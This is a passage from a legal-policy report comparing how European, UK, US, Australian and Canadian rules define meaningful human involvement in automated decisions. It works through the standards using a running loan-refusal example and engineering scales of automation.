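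The scores alone are not enough to determine which rule is right, because the rules reflect different views about whether strength in one respect makes up for weakness in another. Multiplying the scores gives 0.1 for Reviewer 1 and about 0.08 for Reviewer 2, which reverses the weakest-ingredient ranking. Both methods still give zero to anyone who completely lacks an ingredient. A weighted average ranks Reviewer 2 higher only if time counts for more than 44 per cent of it.

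A plain average is seriously flawed because a reviewer with no authority but perfect scores on everything else averages 0.8 without being able to change any decision. The weakest-ingredient rule, which uses only the lowest score, avoids this problem but ignores the ways one ingredient can make up for another, as when a well-organised file saves the reviewer time. It also needs a common scale for judging, for example, whether a half-trained reviewer is worse than a half-independent one.

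Separate minimums avoid that comparison. The law can require enough authority, training, time and so on, and treat the involvement as meaningful only if the reviewer has all of them. This is a version of the weakest-ingredient rule, since falling short on any one is decisive, but each minimum can be measured in its own unit. It is also closest to most of the regulators' wording.

- **ICO.** The ICO joins its five criteria with "and" and wants reviewers to apply them every time, which implies a minimum for each. Reviewer 1 would probably fail the one about taking account of the data, because two minutes is too short. The ICO repeats the British Act's requirement to consider profiling, but it gives no method for weighing this against the five criteria.
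- **AEPD.** The employee with 100 reports a day is almost exactly Reviewer 1: competent, qualified and well equipped, but without time. The AEPD concludes that such a workload can make supervision unfeasible in practice, so a severe shortage of one ingredient is decisive. Like the EU guidelines, it refers to the "degree" of involvement, but it gives no formula for calculating it.
- **EDPS.** If a condition is necessary, nothing else can compensate for its absence. That is a weakest-ingredient rule for the EDPS's four conditions. Time and expertise are not among the four, and the EDPS treats them mainly as recommendations, so it is less clear that Reviewer 1 fails.
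- **Dutch authority.** The consultation version was explicitly "not a checklist", and the circumstances of each case were to be decisive. This implies an overall judgement, in which strengths may offset weaknesses as they do in an average, though without any arithmetic. But the authority also warned that if reviewers have no room to decide which information is relevant, the decision could still count as solely automated.
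- **Joint Committee.** In Crick's summary, the reviewer must be *sufficiently* informed and independent. This implies a minimum for each of those two qualities.

None of these bodies gives numerical values for the minimums. If the minimum is 0.5 for every ingredient, Reviewer 2 passes and Reviewer 1 fails, but if it is 0.7, both fail. The yes-or-no test therefore depends on several judgements of degree, and two careful regulators using the same list could disagree about the same reviewer.

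### A reviewer who always agrees

Suppose the lender's software is right in all 1,000 cases, so an officer who reads every file carefully changes none of them.

The AEPD's criteria mostly concern what the reviewer is able to do, so the officer could meet them without overriding any decision. The officer would not meet the EDPS's definition of meaningful oversight, which is active involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions, because this officer has not improved any. The EDPS did not propose that definition as a legal test, and lawmakers should not adopt it as one, because the same officer doing the same work would then become meaningfully involved only when the software got worse. They should instead ask whether the officer would have changed a refusal if the file had called for it. The ICO's phrase about ensuring "actual impact on the outcome" also makes more sense read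 this way, since it would otherwise exclude a careful reviewer who agreed with the system.

A high rate of agreement is still a reason to look more closely. The EDPS cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, in which police followed the recommendation in 95 per cent of cases. That figure shows little by itself. Suppose a system that gives one of two answers is right in 950 of 1,000 cases, and reviewers override it 50 times, so they also agree with it 95 per cent of the time. No errors remain if they override the 50 wrong answers, but there are 100 errors if they override 50 correct ones.

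The EDPS suggests that when people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it operated alone. An organisation could also test its reviewers. Some X-ray screening equipment inserts images of fictional threats at unpredictable moments to keep operators attentive. A lender could similarly add invented applications with deliberately wrong scores and count how many its officers catch.

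### A reviewer who must justify only disagreement

Many organisations would find it natural to ask for reasons only when a reviewer rejects the software's output. The EDPS says that reviewers may need to give feedback or an explanation in that case, and such explanations can help engineers find faults. Asking for reasons does not change the reviewer's legal power to reject the output.

A reviewer is less independent when disagreeing with the software takes more work than agreeing with it. An officer who spends twenty minutes on each file can finish 24 in an eight-hour day. If every override also requires a ten-minute memo, the memos for six overrides take an hour, which is enough time to review three more files. An officer with a daily target then has a reason to agree with the software that is unrelated to the applicants.

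Some good reasons for disagreement are also hard to write down. The Dutch authority gives the example of a job interviewer who doubts a candidate's leadership qualities, while an algorithm has rated the candidate 9 based on a cover letter. The interviewer's impression is harder to explain than a number, and the interviewer may start to doubt it. The authority therefore treats human discretion as a separate ingredient of meaningful involvement, although it accepts that discretion can introduce biases that an algorithm lacks.

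Whether the involvement is still meaningful depends on the size of the burden. Having to write a one-line note for each override would probably leave it meaningful, but having to defend each one before a manager might not, because the AEPD counts it as a form of pressure if disputing a decision has bad consequences for the reviewer. The lender could remove the imbalance by requiring brief reasons for agreement as well. The ICO already advises organisations to record how the person was involved, and this advice applies whichever way the decision goes.

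### A designer who sees no case

The manager who sets the criteria can have more influence than any reviewer, since raising the lender's pass mark may lead to hundreds of applicants being refused loans. The ICO nevertheless does not count design as meaningful involvement, because design happens long before there is a decision about a particular person. The ICO applies the same reasoning to the managers and psychologists who help configure models for scoring job candidates.

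This case also shows why an average is a poor rule. The designer could score 1 for authority, competence and independence, and 0 for information about the applicant and time spent on the file, which averages 0.6. Reviewer 2, who reads the applications, has the same average. The designer would fail if each factor had its own minimum. That fits the purpose of the European rule, because an applicant cannot explain a hospital stay to a designer who finished work on the software last year.

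The ICO treats some choices made in advance as human decisions. If a business decides which payment cards it will accept, software that rejects a card is only carrying out that decision, and the rules on automated decisions do not apply. The ICO distinguishes these cases by whether the system evaluates personal information. On that basis, a lender that automatically turns away everyone under 18 is probably applying a person's rule, while one that estimates each applicant's ability to repay is letting software decide.

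A pass mark combines a human rule with an automated score. Suppose a manager set the pass mark at 600 and the software gave an applicant 590. The ICO's example of a lettings platform suggests that the rejection would be the software's decision. The platform's software evaluates people's letting history and payment behaviour, then allows or prevents the lease, and the ICO treats the result as the system's own decision. The lender could argue that its software merely applied the manager's rule, but the manager decided only what should happen to people who score below 600, and the software alone determined that this applicant was one of them.

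## Laws that draw the line at partial automation

Article 22 and its British replacement stop applying once a person is meaningfully involved in a decision. Lawmakers can keep a yes-or-no test but move its threshold, so that the duties still apply when a competent person has considered the case. Of six recent laws, California's takes the least human involvement to stop its duties from applying, and the EU's directive on platform work takes the most.

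Extending a law to partial automation protects more people, including the applicants in version D, whose officer reads every file with the score available. It can also impose duties on people who use ordinary tools, because a manager who sorts job candidates in a spreadsheet is using software to help decide about people.

### California: "replace or substantially replace"

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) apply to any technology that handles personal information and whose computations "replace human decisionmaking or substantially replace human decisionmaking". "Substantially" suggests that a person could still do part of the work. But the regulations define the phrase as using the technology's output to make a decision "without human involvement", and a reviewer counts as involved only if he or she:

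- knows how to interpret and use the output to make the decision;
- reviews and analyses the output and any other information relevant to making or changing the decision; and
- has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

A reviewer must meet every one of these requirements to count, so the threshold is close to the British one despite the broader wording. Time is not on the list. When commenters asked the California Privacy Protection Agency to add it, the agency replied in *FSOR Appendix B* that analysing an output already includes "devoting the necessary time and resources". On that reading, the clerk in version B, who spends ten seconds on each refusal, is not involved. But the agency did not include this explanation in the regulation itself, where a business would look first.

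Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The duties apply only to significant decisions, which the payments trade publication PYMNTS lists as decisions about lending, housing, education, work and healthcare. A business must give notice before it uses the technology, let people opt out, and explain the logic and the outcome to anyone who asks. The opt-out has exceptions, including one for businesses that let people appeal the decision to a person.

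Earlier drafts of California's rules covered more decisions. In 2023 the California Privacy Protection Agency proposed to cover systems that facilitate human decisions even "in part", according to the National Law Review. A March 2024 draft (California Privacy Protection Agency, 2024) gave the example of a score that a human reviewer uses as "a primary factor". The formal proposal in November 2024 covered technology that would "substantially facilitate" human decision-making by producing output used as a "key factor" in the person's decision. In May 2025 the agency changed "facilitate" to "replace", which excluded decisions in which a qualified reviewer considers the file but relies heavily on the score.

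The change also affected calculators, databases, spreadsheets and similar software. The final text excludes these tools "provided that they do not replace human decisionmaking". Under the earlier wording, a spreadsheet lost this exclusion if it substantially facilitated a person's decision. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *CPPA Draft Risk Assessment and Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations* gave the example of a business that uses spreadsheet formulas to determine which employees to dismiss.

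The final proviso may have a gap, because it includes "replace" but not "substantially replace". On a literal reading, a spreadsheet whose results a clerk approves without looking might escape the rules, although a purpose-built scoring program used the same way would not. The California Privacy Protection Agency evidently did not intend this, since its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* explains that businesses cannot avoid their duties by using the listed tools to make significant decisions without human involvement.

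### The dispute over California's definition

Opponents of a wide rule argued that the California Privacy Protection Agency had no power to write one. Proposition 24, which voters approved in 2020, directed the agency to regulate "automated decisionmaking technology" but did not define the term. One submission published by the agency argued that "automated decisionmaking" was a term of art from European privacy law, and so meant solely automated decisions. CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, objected that the draft conflicted with existing statutory rights and exemptions. Although it had already narrowed the rule, the agency replied that its mandate was not limited to "solely" automated decisions. It had a good case, because the statute expressly includes profiling, and a profile can inform a person's decision as easily as a computer's.

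Commenters' other main objection was that even the revised definition would cover everyday software, such as hiring platforms, inventory systems and programs that determine who qualifies for a routine bonus. Bloomberg Government's *California's ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape* reports similar complaints about spreadsheets and calculators, and says that Governor Gavin Newsom urged caution to avoid stifling the industry. These worries were more justified under the 2023 draft than under the final rule. An inventory system does not usually make decisions about people. The bonus program is a better example, since decisions about pay count as significant decisions and a formula may make them without human review.

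One group of commenters wanted a decision based solely on a calculator to stay outside the rules, even if such a decision was "perhaps not advisable". The agency refused because businesses could then use a listed tool to avoid the rules. The agency was right, because an applicant who is turned down has the same interest in being heard whether the lender used a neural network or a spreadsheet formula.

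The same group proposed asking whether reviewers were equipped to analyse outputs "when appropriate", instead of requiring them to review each result, but the agency kept its wording. Under the proposed test, the lender in version C could have argued that its officer was qualified and had sensibly chosen to read only the 150 borderline files. The other 850 applicants would then have lost their rights under the rules, even though nobody had read their files.

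Critics on the other side thought the agency had conceded too much. They argued that companies could now avoid the rules with minimal human involvement, and that people tend to rely too heavily on automated systems. Some wanted the rules to cover any system that assists a decision, or at least those that people rely on heavily. Another group said that changing "facilitate" to "replace" significantly weakened the rule. If the agency kept the change, the group wanted reviewers to have enough time and resources, and a description of the system's logic from its developer. Several warned that businesses would certify themselves out of the rules, as they said employers had done in New York City.

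The agency answered that a business cannot certify itself out of the rules, because they apply to what its reviewers actually do. This is legally correct, but the business still makes the first judgement about its own reviewers. The agency's answer on automation bias was weaker. It cited existing laws against discrimination and the requirement that reviewers analyse the output. If no one has discriminated, neither helps an applicant whose reviewer analyses the score but trusts it too much.

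Both sides claimed the voters' support. Some business-minded commenters said voters had not intended to regulate routine software, while Consumer Watchdog's *CA Privacy Agency OKs Watered Down Algorithmic Regulations* called the final rules "gutted" and said Californians had voted for stronger ones, but the group conceded that the rules gave Californians more protection than most states offer. Both sides also cited Europe. Some critics wanted to restore the 2023 draft and align it with the GDPR, but that draft was much broader than the GDPR's Article 22.

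The agency described decisions without human involvement as a "higher-risk use" and said that it was narrowing the rules to simplify implementation "at this time". It never said that decisions made with human help were safe, and it may widen the rules again.

### New York City: the heaviest factor

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to have hiring and promotion software audited for bias and to tell candidates about it. Gibson Dunn's *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers* quotes the law as covering tools used "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The word "assist" implies that the law may still apply when a person makes the decision.

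Rules from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, in force since July 2023, narrow that phrase to three cases (NYC DCWP, 2023). An employer falls within the law if it relies solely on a simplified output, such as a score or ranking; gives that output more weight than any other criterion; or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human decisions.

The test of weight is relative, which produces odd results. Suppose one employer gives a software score 30 per cent of the weight and seven other criteria 10 per cent each. The law applies because the score is the heaviest factor. A second employer gives the score 45 per cent and an interview 55 per cent. The law does not apply, although the score has one and a half times the weight it has at the first employer. Even an equal split between score and interview falls outside the law. The rule about overruling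 covers some of these cases. If the second employer rejects everyone who scores below 50, however good the interview, it is using the score to overrule a human judgement, and the law applies.

New York's wording covers more of the decisions in which a person takes a real part than California's does, as long as the software's output carries the most weight. It excludes many ordinary tools in a different way, by covering only outputs derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or artificial intelligence. An employer can fall outside the law by giving one other criterion slightly more weight than the output. The test also depends on people assigning weights, and a recruiter who reads a CV, glances at the score and forms an impression may be unable to say which counted for more.

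### Australia: "substantially and directly related"

Australia's new duty starts on 10 December 2026. According to the law firm Corrs, it applies if an organisation has arranged for a computer program to make a decision, or to do something "substantially and directly related to making" one. The decision must be one that could reasonably be expected to significantly affect a person's rights or interests, and the program must use that person's information. The program doesn't have to outweigh every other factor, so the duty can cover a human decision even if the human decision-maker gave more weight to something else.

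According to Hamilton Locke's *Transparency in automated decision-making*, the organisation's privacy policy must then state what kinds of personal information the programs use. It must also list the kinds of decisions made solely by software separately from those in which software only does something substantially and directly related to making the decision. An applicant who reads the policy can therefore learn that a lender uses scores, even if an officer makes every decision. But the policy does not have to explain any particular refusal.

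The boundary is unclear. The OAIC's *ADM Issues Paper* (2026), from Australia's privacy regulator, asked organisations where they thought it should lie. DECA (2026), an industry body, reproduces the regulator's question, which suggests factors such as how far people rely on the output, how able and likely they are to override it, and whether it is advisory or decisive. The regulator asked respondents to rank these factors, so it had evidently not settled how to weigh them. Allens (2026), another law firm, listed the threshold among the remaining uncertainties. DECA wanted worked examples and "decisive calls" on which activities fell within the duty, so that most businesses could manage without a lawyer.

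The Governance Institute (2026) proposed limiting the cost by narrowing the definition of "computer program" to programs that "think, act or learn autonomously" on behalf of humans. That would exclude many spreadsheets, but it might also exclude a fixed formula that refuses loans to everyone below a certain income, unless "act" is broad enough to include it. Software can do serious harm without learning anything, as Australia's Robodebt scheme did with simple income averaging. The institute also said its definition would cover decisions made without human oversight, which would undo much of the law's extension to decisions that software only assists.

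### Colorado: "materially influence"

Neither of Colorado's two laws on the subject is in force in early December 2026. The state passed an AI Act in 2024 and later postponed it to 30 June 2026. A federal court blocked its enforcement in April 2026 (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026), and the legislature repealed it before it took effect. Its replacement, which the governor signed on 14 May, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. A lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, could delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

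The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to technology "used to materially influence a consequential decision". According to Mayer Brown (2026), the output must be a more than trivial factor in the decision and must also affect the outcome, for example by scoring, ranking or recommending, or by "otherwise meaningfully altering how the decision is made". This appears to be a lower threshold than the Australian "substantially", though no court has compared them.

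The condition about outcomes could be hard to apply. Suppose an officer in version D would have refused 900 of the 1,000 applicants without seeing the score, and the score changed the outcome for the other 100. On a strict reading, the software affected only those 100 outcomes, and the lender cannot tell which they were. The reference to altering how a decision is made supports a broader reading, under which it is enough that the officer seriously considers the score. That is also the only reading a lender could apply before it decides.

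Colorado's law covers many more decisions than California's, but it excludes clerical and incidental uses, along with routine technologies such as calculators and databases. Its duties are also lighter than those in the repealed 2024 law. Scace writes that the old law required users of AI systems to take steps against algorithmic discrimination, whereas the new one concentrates on notice. A lender can more easily accept a wide definition if its main duty is to tell people about the software.

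### The AI Act's exemption for systems with little influence

The EU's AI Act normally classes AI systems used in certain areas, including recruitment and credit scoring, as high-risk, which brings extra duties. Article 6(3) exempts a system that poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence the outcome of decision-making. A system may qualify if, for instance, it performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents by type, or only prepares for a person's assessment.

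The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. A program that estimates whether an individual will repay a loan does this, so the lender's software would be high-risk in all four versions, even with twenty minutes of careful reading. That status depends on what the system is for, whereas Article 22 applies based on what happened in an applicant's case.

High-risk status brings extensive duties, including the human oversight required by Article 14, so companies have good reason to seek the exemption. They could try to do this by dividing a system into parts that each look harmless. For example, one program might extract candidates' qualifications, another compare them with the job description and a third rank the results. The first might pass as a procedural task on its own, but together the three determine whom the recruiter sees. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the European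 Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat linked systems as a single system if their joint outputs "materially influence an individual decision".

The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 June. Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* reports that the draft refers to a proposed timetable under which the rules for these areas would apply from 2 December 2027, subject to the final legislation.

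### The Platform Work Directive: "taken or supported"

The EU's widest wording is in *Directive 2024/2831* (2024), which covers only people who work through digital platforms, such as Uber's drivers. According to the law firm Ogletree, a platform must explain, without undue delay, "any decision taken or supported by" an automated decision-making system. The worker can challenge the decision and must receive a written reply within two weeks. No qualifier such as "substantially" or "materially" limits "supported", so the platform must still explain a decision that a manager makes after considering a driver's automated rating. However, Ogletree reads the duty as excluding independent contractors, which could leave out many of the people who most need it.

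The directive separately requires a human being to make the most serious decisions, which are those to restrict, suspend or end somebody's account. In the Amsterdam case about deactivated Uber drivers, the court had to assess whether employees in Krakow had done more than approve the software's findings. Under the directive, that would no longer determine whether a driver covered by the duty to explain could demand an explanation, because the software had at least supported the decision. But it could still determine whether Uber had acted lawfully, because a token approval probably would not count as a human decision.

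A word as broad as "supported" would cause far more difficulty in a law for all businesses, where it could cover a shop manager who consults a spreadsheet before setting next week's shifts. The directive avoids most of that difficulty by applying only to platforms. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. In *EU Platform Work Directive*, Parekh and Bell expected some member states to find its stricter requirements for automated systems challenging.

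### The four lenders under three wordings

The table applies the wordings from California, New York City and Colorado to the lender's monthly refusals, as if New York City's wording covered loans as well as jobs. It leaves out exemptions for particular lenders or kinds of financial data.

| Version | California: "replace or substantially replace" | New York City: solely relied on, heaviest factor or overruling | Colorado: "materially influence" |
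|---|---|---|---|
| A: software refuses alone | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B: ten-second confirmation | Very probably | Yes | Yes |
| C: 150 files read, 850 confirmed in bulk | Yes for the 850, if each refusal counts separately | Yes for the 850; for the 150, only if the score outweighs every other factor or overrules the officer | Yes for the 850; very probably for the 150 |
| D: twenty minutes on each file | No, if the officer is competent and has authority | Only if the score outweighs every other factor or overrules the officer | Probably |

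The wording makes little difference in versions A and B. Moving from California's line to Colorado's covers up to 150 more refusals a month in version C and up to 1,000 more in version D. Those applicants learn that a score played a part, which gives them a reason to check the data behind it. Colorado's law probably covers both the lender in version A, which pays for no review, and the lender in version D, which pays for a careful review of every file.

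The outcome for version D is least predictable under New York's wording. If the officer treats income, debts, payment history and the score as separate factors, the score may carry the most weight of the four. But if the officer combines the first three into one judgement about affordability, that judgement may outweigh the score, and the same refusal would then fall outside the law.

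## Graded scales of human involvement

Moving a threshold changes who gets protection, but each refusal is still either covered or not. A graded scale would recognise levels between a decision made entirely by a machine and one made entirely by a person. Engineers drew up such scales long before lawmakers took an interest, because they had to decide how much of a task to hand to a computer.

### Ten levels of automation

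In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank ranked ten ways of dividing a decision between a person and a computer, in a report on remote-controlled undersea vehicles. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens restated the levels in 2000, roughly as follows:

1. The computer offers no help, and the person does everything.
2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options down to a few.
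4. It suggests one option.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto the suggestion, then acts.
7. It acts automatically and then informs the person.
8. It acts and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts and informs the person only if its program calls for it.
10. It does everything and ignores the person.

A higher level means the computer has more authority, regardless of how much care the person takes. The lender in version B is at level 5, because a refusal goes out once the clerk confirms it. Version D is at about level 4, because the software in effect suggests a refusal and an officer decides. The two versions are only about one level apart, although one check takes ten seconds and the other takes twenty minutes. Version A is at level 7 or higher, depending on what the software reports to staff afterwards.

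A single number also cannot show which parts of the work the computer does. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens therefore graded four stages of a task separately, namely gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Suppose software at lender X collects and scores all the data, and an officer makes the decision and sends the letter. The levels might be 10, 10, 1 and 1. At lender Y, employees interview applicants and write the assessments, then software applies a pass mark and sends the letters, which gives 1, 1, 10 and 10. Both lenders average 5.5, but the officer at lender X can change the outcome, while the employees at lender Y cannot stop a refusal. Applicants at lender Y can, however, tell an employee about a hospital stay, whereas the officer at lender X knows only what the software collected.

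### In, on and out of the loop

Another common set of terms describes people's position relative to a "loop", the cycle in which a system takes in data and produces an output. A person in the loop takes part in each decision. A person on the loop watches the system and can step in. When people are out of the loop, the system runs without their participation or supervision. These terms have a long history in the debate on autonomous weapons, but people now use them loosely. Baum and Laux (2026) point out in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that "human-in-the-loop" can mean a worker who labels examples for a learning system or a manager who can override a hiring recommendation.

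Baum and Laux redefine "in the loop" and "on the loop" by the person's causal role. A person in the loop is constitutive, meaning that the process cannot produce a decision without them. A person on the loop is corrective, meaning that the process produces decisions by default but the person can prevent, change or override them. Baum and Laux compare the constitutive person to a gate and the corrective person to a switch. On the engineers' scale, the change from constitutive to corrective counts as one step, the same size as the others, from level 5, where the computer needs approval, to level 6, where it proceeds unless a person vetoes the decision.

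Requiring the officer's approval differs in kind from giving the officer time to veto, although each arrangement can be better or worse by degree. Version D produces about 50 refusals each working day. If the officer is ill, all 50 letters wait when the lender needs approval, but they all go out when the officer has only an hour to veto each refusal. The lender could extend the veto period to a day or a week, which would give the officer more opportunity to step in, but any refusal the officer had not vetoed would still take effect when the period ended.

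Moving from approval to monitoring also changes the kind of work a person does, not just the amount. Baum and Laux draw on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 analysis of the "ironies of automation", in which she found that automating a task often leaves people with a harder job and less practice at it. An officer who watches a screen for rare mistakes has to stay alert without the familiarity that comes from approving files.

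Corrective involvement also varies in its timing, and the differences matter to applicants:

- **Synchronous.** Someone can step in before a particular decision takes effect. A lender that holds its refusals until a weekly check would still fall into this group, because the check comes before the letters go out.
- **Asynchronous.** Someone reviews past decisions and adjusts the system for the future, like the engineer who checks version A's refusal rates every week.
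- **Anticipatory.** Someone sets limits in advance and revises them in light of how the system behaves. A manager who adjusts the pass mark after seeing the results might qualify. Baum and Laux class a choice that nobody can revisit as ordinary design.

Only synchronous correction can stop a wrong refusal before it takes effect on an applicant. If a monitor vetoes three of 1,000 refusals, only those three outcomes depended on the monitor. Baum and Laux do not dismiss the monitoring of the other 997, since the monitor would have stopped a faulty refusal. But that is true only if the monitor was paying attention and could recognize a fault.

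Baum and Laux add a separate question about the person's thinking, which is whether they could in principle have reached the same judgement without the computer. A judge who weighs a computer's prediction of reoffending alongside independent legal reasoning could have, but a surgeon who sees tissue through a computer-generated overlay could not. Baum and Laux accept that this difference is a matter of degree. A loan officer who has worked with the same score for ten years may have learnt to see applicants much as the score rates them, and would then be a less independent check than a new colleague in the same job.

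These distinctions make it hard to rank human involvement on a single scale. Version B's clerk is a gate, because no refusal goes out without a click. A trained monitor who can stop version A's refusals before they take effect is only a switch. A scale that always ranked gates above switches would place the clerk higher, yet Baum and Laux argue that a well-prepared monitor may provide better oversight than a perfunctory approver. Whether someone is a gate or a switch also depends on what counts as the process. In their example, a car needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes but chooses its own route unless the driver objects, so the driver is a gate for lane changes and a switch for the route.

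### Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making

Canada has the best-known official system of levels, set out in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The federal government launched the directive in 2019 and has revised it several times. The latest amendment listed in the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* is dated 24 June 2025. The directive binds about 97 federal institutions but not private companies.

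A department first checks whether the directive covers its system. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers any system that makes or supports an administrative decision at any point in the process, even if an officer makes the final decision. Providing a score, a recommendation or a summary of a client's information is enough. The system need not use AI, but it must replace or assist human judgement. This excludes systems that check whether someone has filled in every mandatory field or apply a clear legal age limit of 18. The directive also excludes systems from before April 2020 unless the department has significantly modified them.

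The directive begins with a yes-or-no test, but its threshold is much lower than Article 22's. Adding a careful reviewer does not exempt a department from the directive.

The department then completes the questionnaire in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, once at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into use, and publishes the final results. The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about measures to reduce it, worth up to 77. The risk questions cover the project, the system, the algorithm, the type of decision, its effects and the data. If a department earns at least 80 per cent of the points for reducing risk, it may deduct 15 per cent from its risk score. The final risk score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the impact level.

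The level then determines the duties. In the 2023 text, a system at level I or II could make decisions without direct human involvement, while levels III and IV required specific points for human intervention and a final decision by a person. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed changes ahead of the 2025 amendment that kept this division and described people's role more fully. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) gives the same basic rule for levels III and IV, based on the 2023 text. The last two columns of the table use the 2024 proposals.

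| Level | Score | Expected effects | Human involvement | Approval of the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none; brief and easily reversible | People check the system's quality and can override its decisions | Assistant deputy minister |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate; short-term and probably reversible | As for level I | Assistant deputy minister |
| III | 51–75% | High; possibly ongoing and hard to reverse | A person makes the final decision, after people review the output for accuracy and appropriateness | Deputy head of the department |
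| IV | 76–100% | Very high; perpetual and irreversible | As for level III | Treasury Board |

The four levels of impact thus produce only two levels of human involvement, with the change falling between levels II and III. In Baum and Laux's terms, people have a corrective role at levels I and II and a constitutive role at levels III and IV. Other duties rise at different points. For example, the 2024 proposals required no outside expert review at level I, at least one expert at levels II and III, and at least two at level IV.

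The directive also uses the expected impact to determine the human involvement, whereas a graded scale uses the involvement to determine the duties. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) includes a question about involvement among dozens on other matters, but the only possible answers are full or partial automation.

Near a boundary between levels, a deduction for reducing risk can remove the requirement for a human decision. Suppose a system scores 96 risk points out of 169, or 57 per cent. That is level III, so a person must make each final decision. If the department earns 62 of the 77 points for reducing risk, just over 80 per cent, it may take 15 per cent off its risk score. The new score of 81.6 points is 48 per cent, which is level II, so the software may decide alone. The department could earn those 62 points partly through consultation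 and privacy measures, which are worthwhile but do not give anyone a chance to explain a missed payment to the person who decides.

The score measures more than the impact on people. Questions about data are worth up to 55 points, slightly more than the 52 for questions about impact. Under the tool's instructions, departments choose the lowest-scoring answer when they do not know the right one. This is cautious for questions about reducing risk, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm, but for questions about risk, not knowing the answer can lower the level. The percentages rest on a department's judgements about its own system, so they are less precise than they look.

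*Is This Not Enough?* (2026) examines the published documents of a system that Canada's immigration department uses to triage temporary visa applications. The system was rated level II, so the directive did not require an officer to make the final decision. According to the department's assessment, officers nevertheless make every refusal and the final decision on each application. They do not see the triage rules or the system's analysis, which is meant to keep their judgement independent. This is a sensible precaution against automation bias, but an officer who does not know why the software routed a file as it did cannot correct for a bad reason. The expert review would not have revealed such a problem either, because it mainly evaluated the model rather than how officers made decisions.

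### The four lenders at the Canadian levels

The directive does not cover private lenders, but if a federal department made the loans, all four versions would fall within it. Version D would be covered because the officer has the software's score on file, however long he or she spends reading.

The four versions would probably come out at the same level, because they involve the same data and refusals, and nearly all the questionnaire answers would match. Version A would report full automation and the others partial automation, but that answer would not distinguish the ten-second check from the twenty-minute one. For small loans, level II seems plausible, because a refused applicant can usually apply elsewhere. A loan that someone needs in order to keep their home could reach level III.

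| Version | Lawful at level II? | Lawful at level III? |
|---|---|---|
| A: software refuses alone | Only if staff check the system's quality and can override it | No |
| B: ten-second confirmation | Yes, if staff also check the system's quality | Probably not, because the clerk cannot review a file for accuracy and appropriateness in ten seconds |
| C: 150 files read, 850 confirmed in bulk | Yes, if staff also check the system's quality | For the 150, but probably not for the 850 |
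| D: twenty minutes on each file | Yes, if staff also check the system's quality | Yes |

The results for versions B and C at level III depend on the fuller description in the 2024 proposals. If the only requirement were that a person make the final decision, the department could argue that the clerk's click was enough. An impact scale therefore also needs a standard for meaningful involvement, at least at the levels where it requires a person.

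Applicants in version D gain more in Canada than under Article 22. Under the 2024 proposals, a department at level II or above would have to explain to anyone it refused a benefit or service the main factors behind the software's output and how officers used it. On the Amsterdam court's reading, the GDPR gives these applicants no such right. Version D's department pays for two full-time officers, but their careful review satisfies only one requirement and does not exempt the department from the others.

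### Article 14 of the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act varies the strength of human oversight without using numbered levels. Article 14 covers the systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Developers must design these so that people can oversee them effectively. The oversight measures must match the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against automation bias, override the output and stop the system.

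Article 14 comes closer than Canada's directive to a scale of human involvement because it takes autonomy into account. A system that sends out refusals by itself may need stronger oversight than one that adds a score to a file. Risk and context can reverse that order, so software that automatically sorts small loans might need less oversight than software that advises doctors on surgery. Article 14 does not specify how to weigh the three factors, so a lender cannot calculate the oversight it needs as a Canadian department can. But the lender can fit the oversight to its own system, without an abrupt change at 51 per cent.

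The Act as published in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the date for high-risk systems in areas such as credit and recruitment. The proposed timetable in the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 would move this date to 2 December 2027.

Article 14 mostly requires people who can act as a switch. Baum and Laux contrast it with Article 22 of the GDPR, whose wording they read as requiring a gate. They argue that good oversight under Article 14 may protect people better than a formal approval that satisfies Article 22. Their criticism fits the wording of Article 22 better than its application, because the European authorities already treat token approval as no human involvement. Article 14 is also less uniform than their contrast suggests. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, it generally requires two people to serve as gates by separately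 verifying a match before anyone acts on it.

A lender can comply with one article and breach the other. If version A had expert monitors and a reliable way to stop the software, it might satisfy Article 14, but its refusals would still be solely automated under Article 22 if nobody considered them individually. In version D, the officer's reading keeps the refusals outside Article 22, but the lender might still breach Article 14 if nobody could tell that the score had begun to go wrong for a whole group of applicants.

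The officer in version D could take on both jobs. Baum and Laux warn that this creates a conflict, because the officer would oversee a process that depends on his or her own work. They suggest separating the layers where possible, so that someone else examines patterns across many decisions. For example, the lender might have a colleague compare refusal rates each month. The lender would still need the officer, because refusal rates don't show that one applicant was in hospital last year.

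### Palmiotto's taxonomy for migration and asylum

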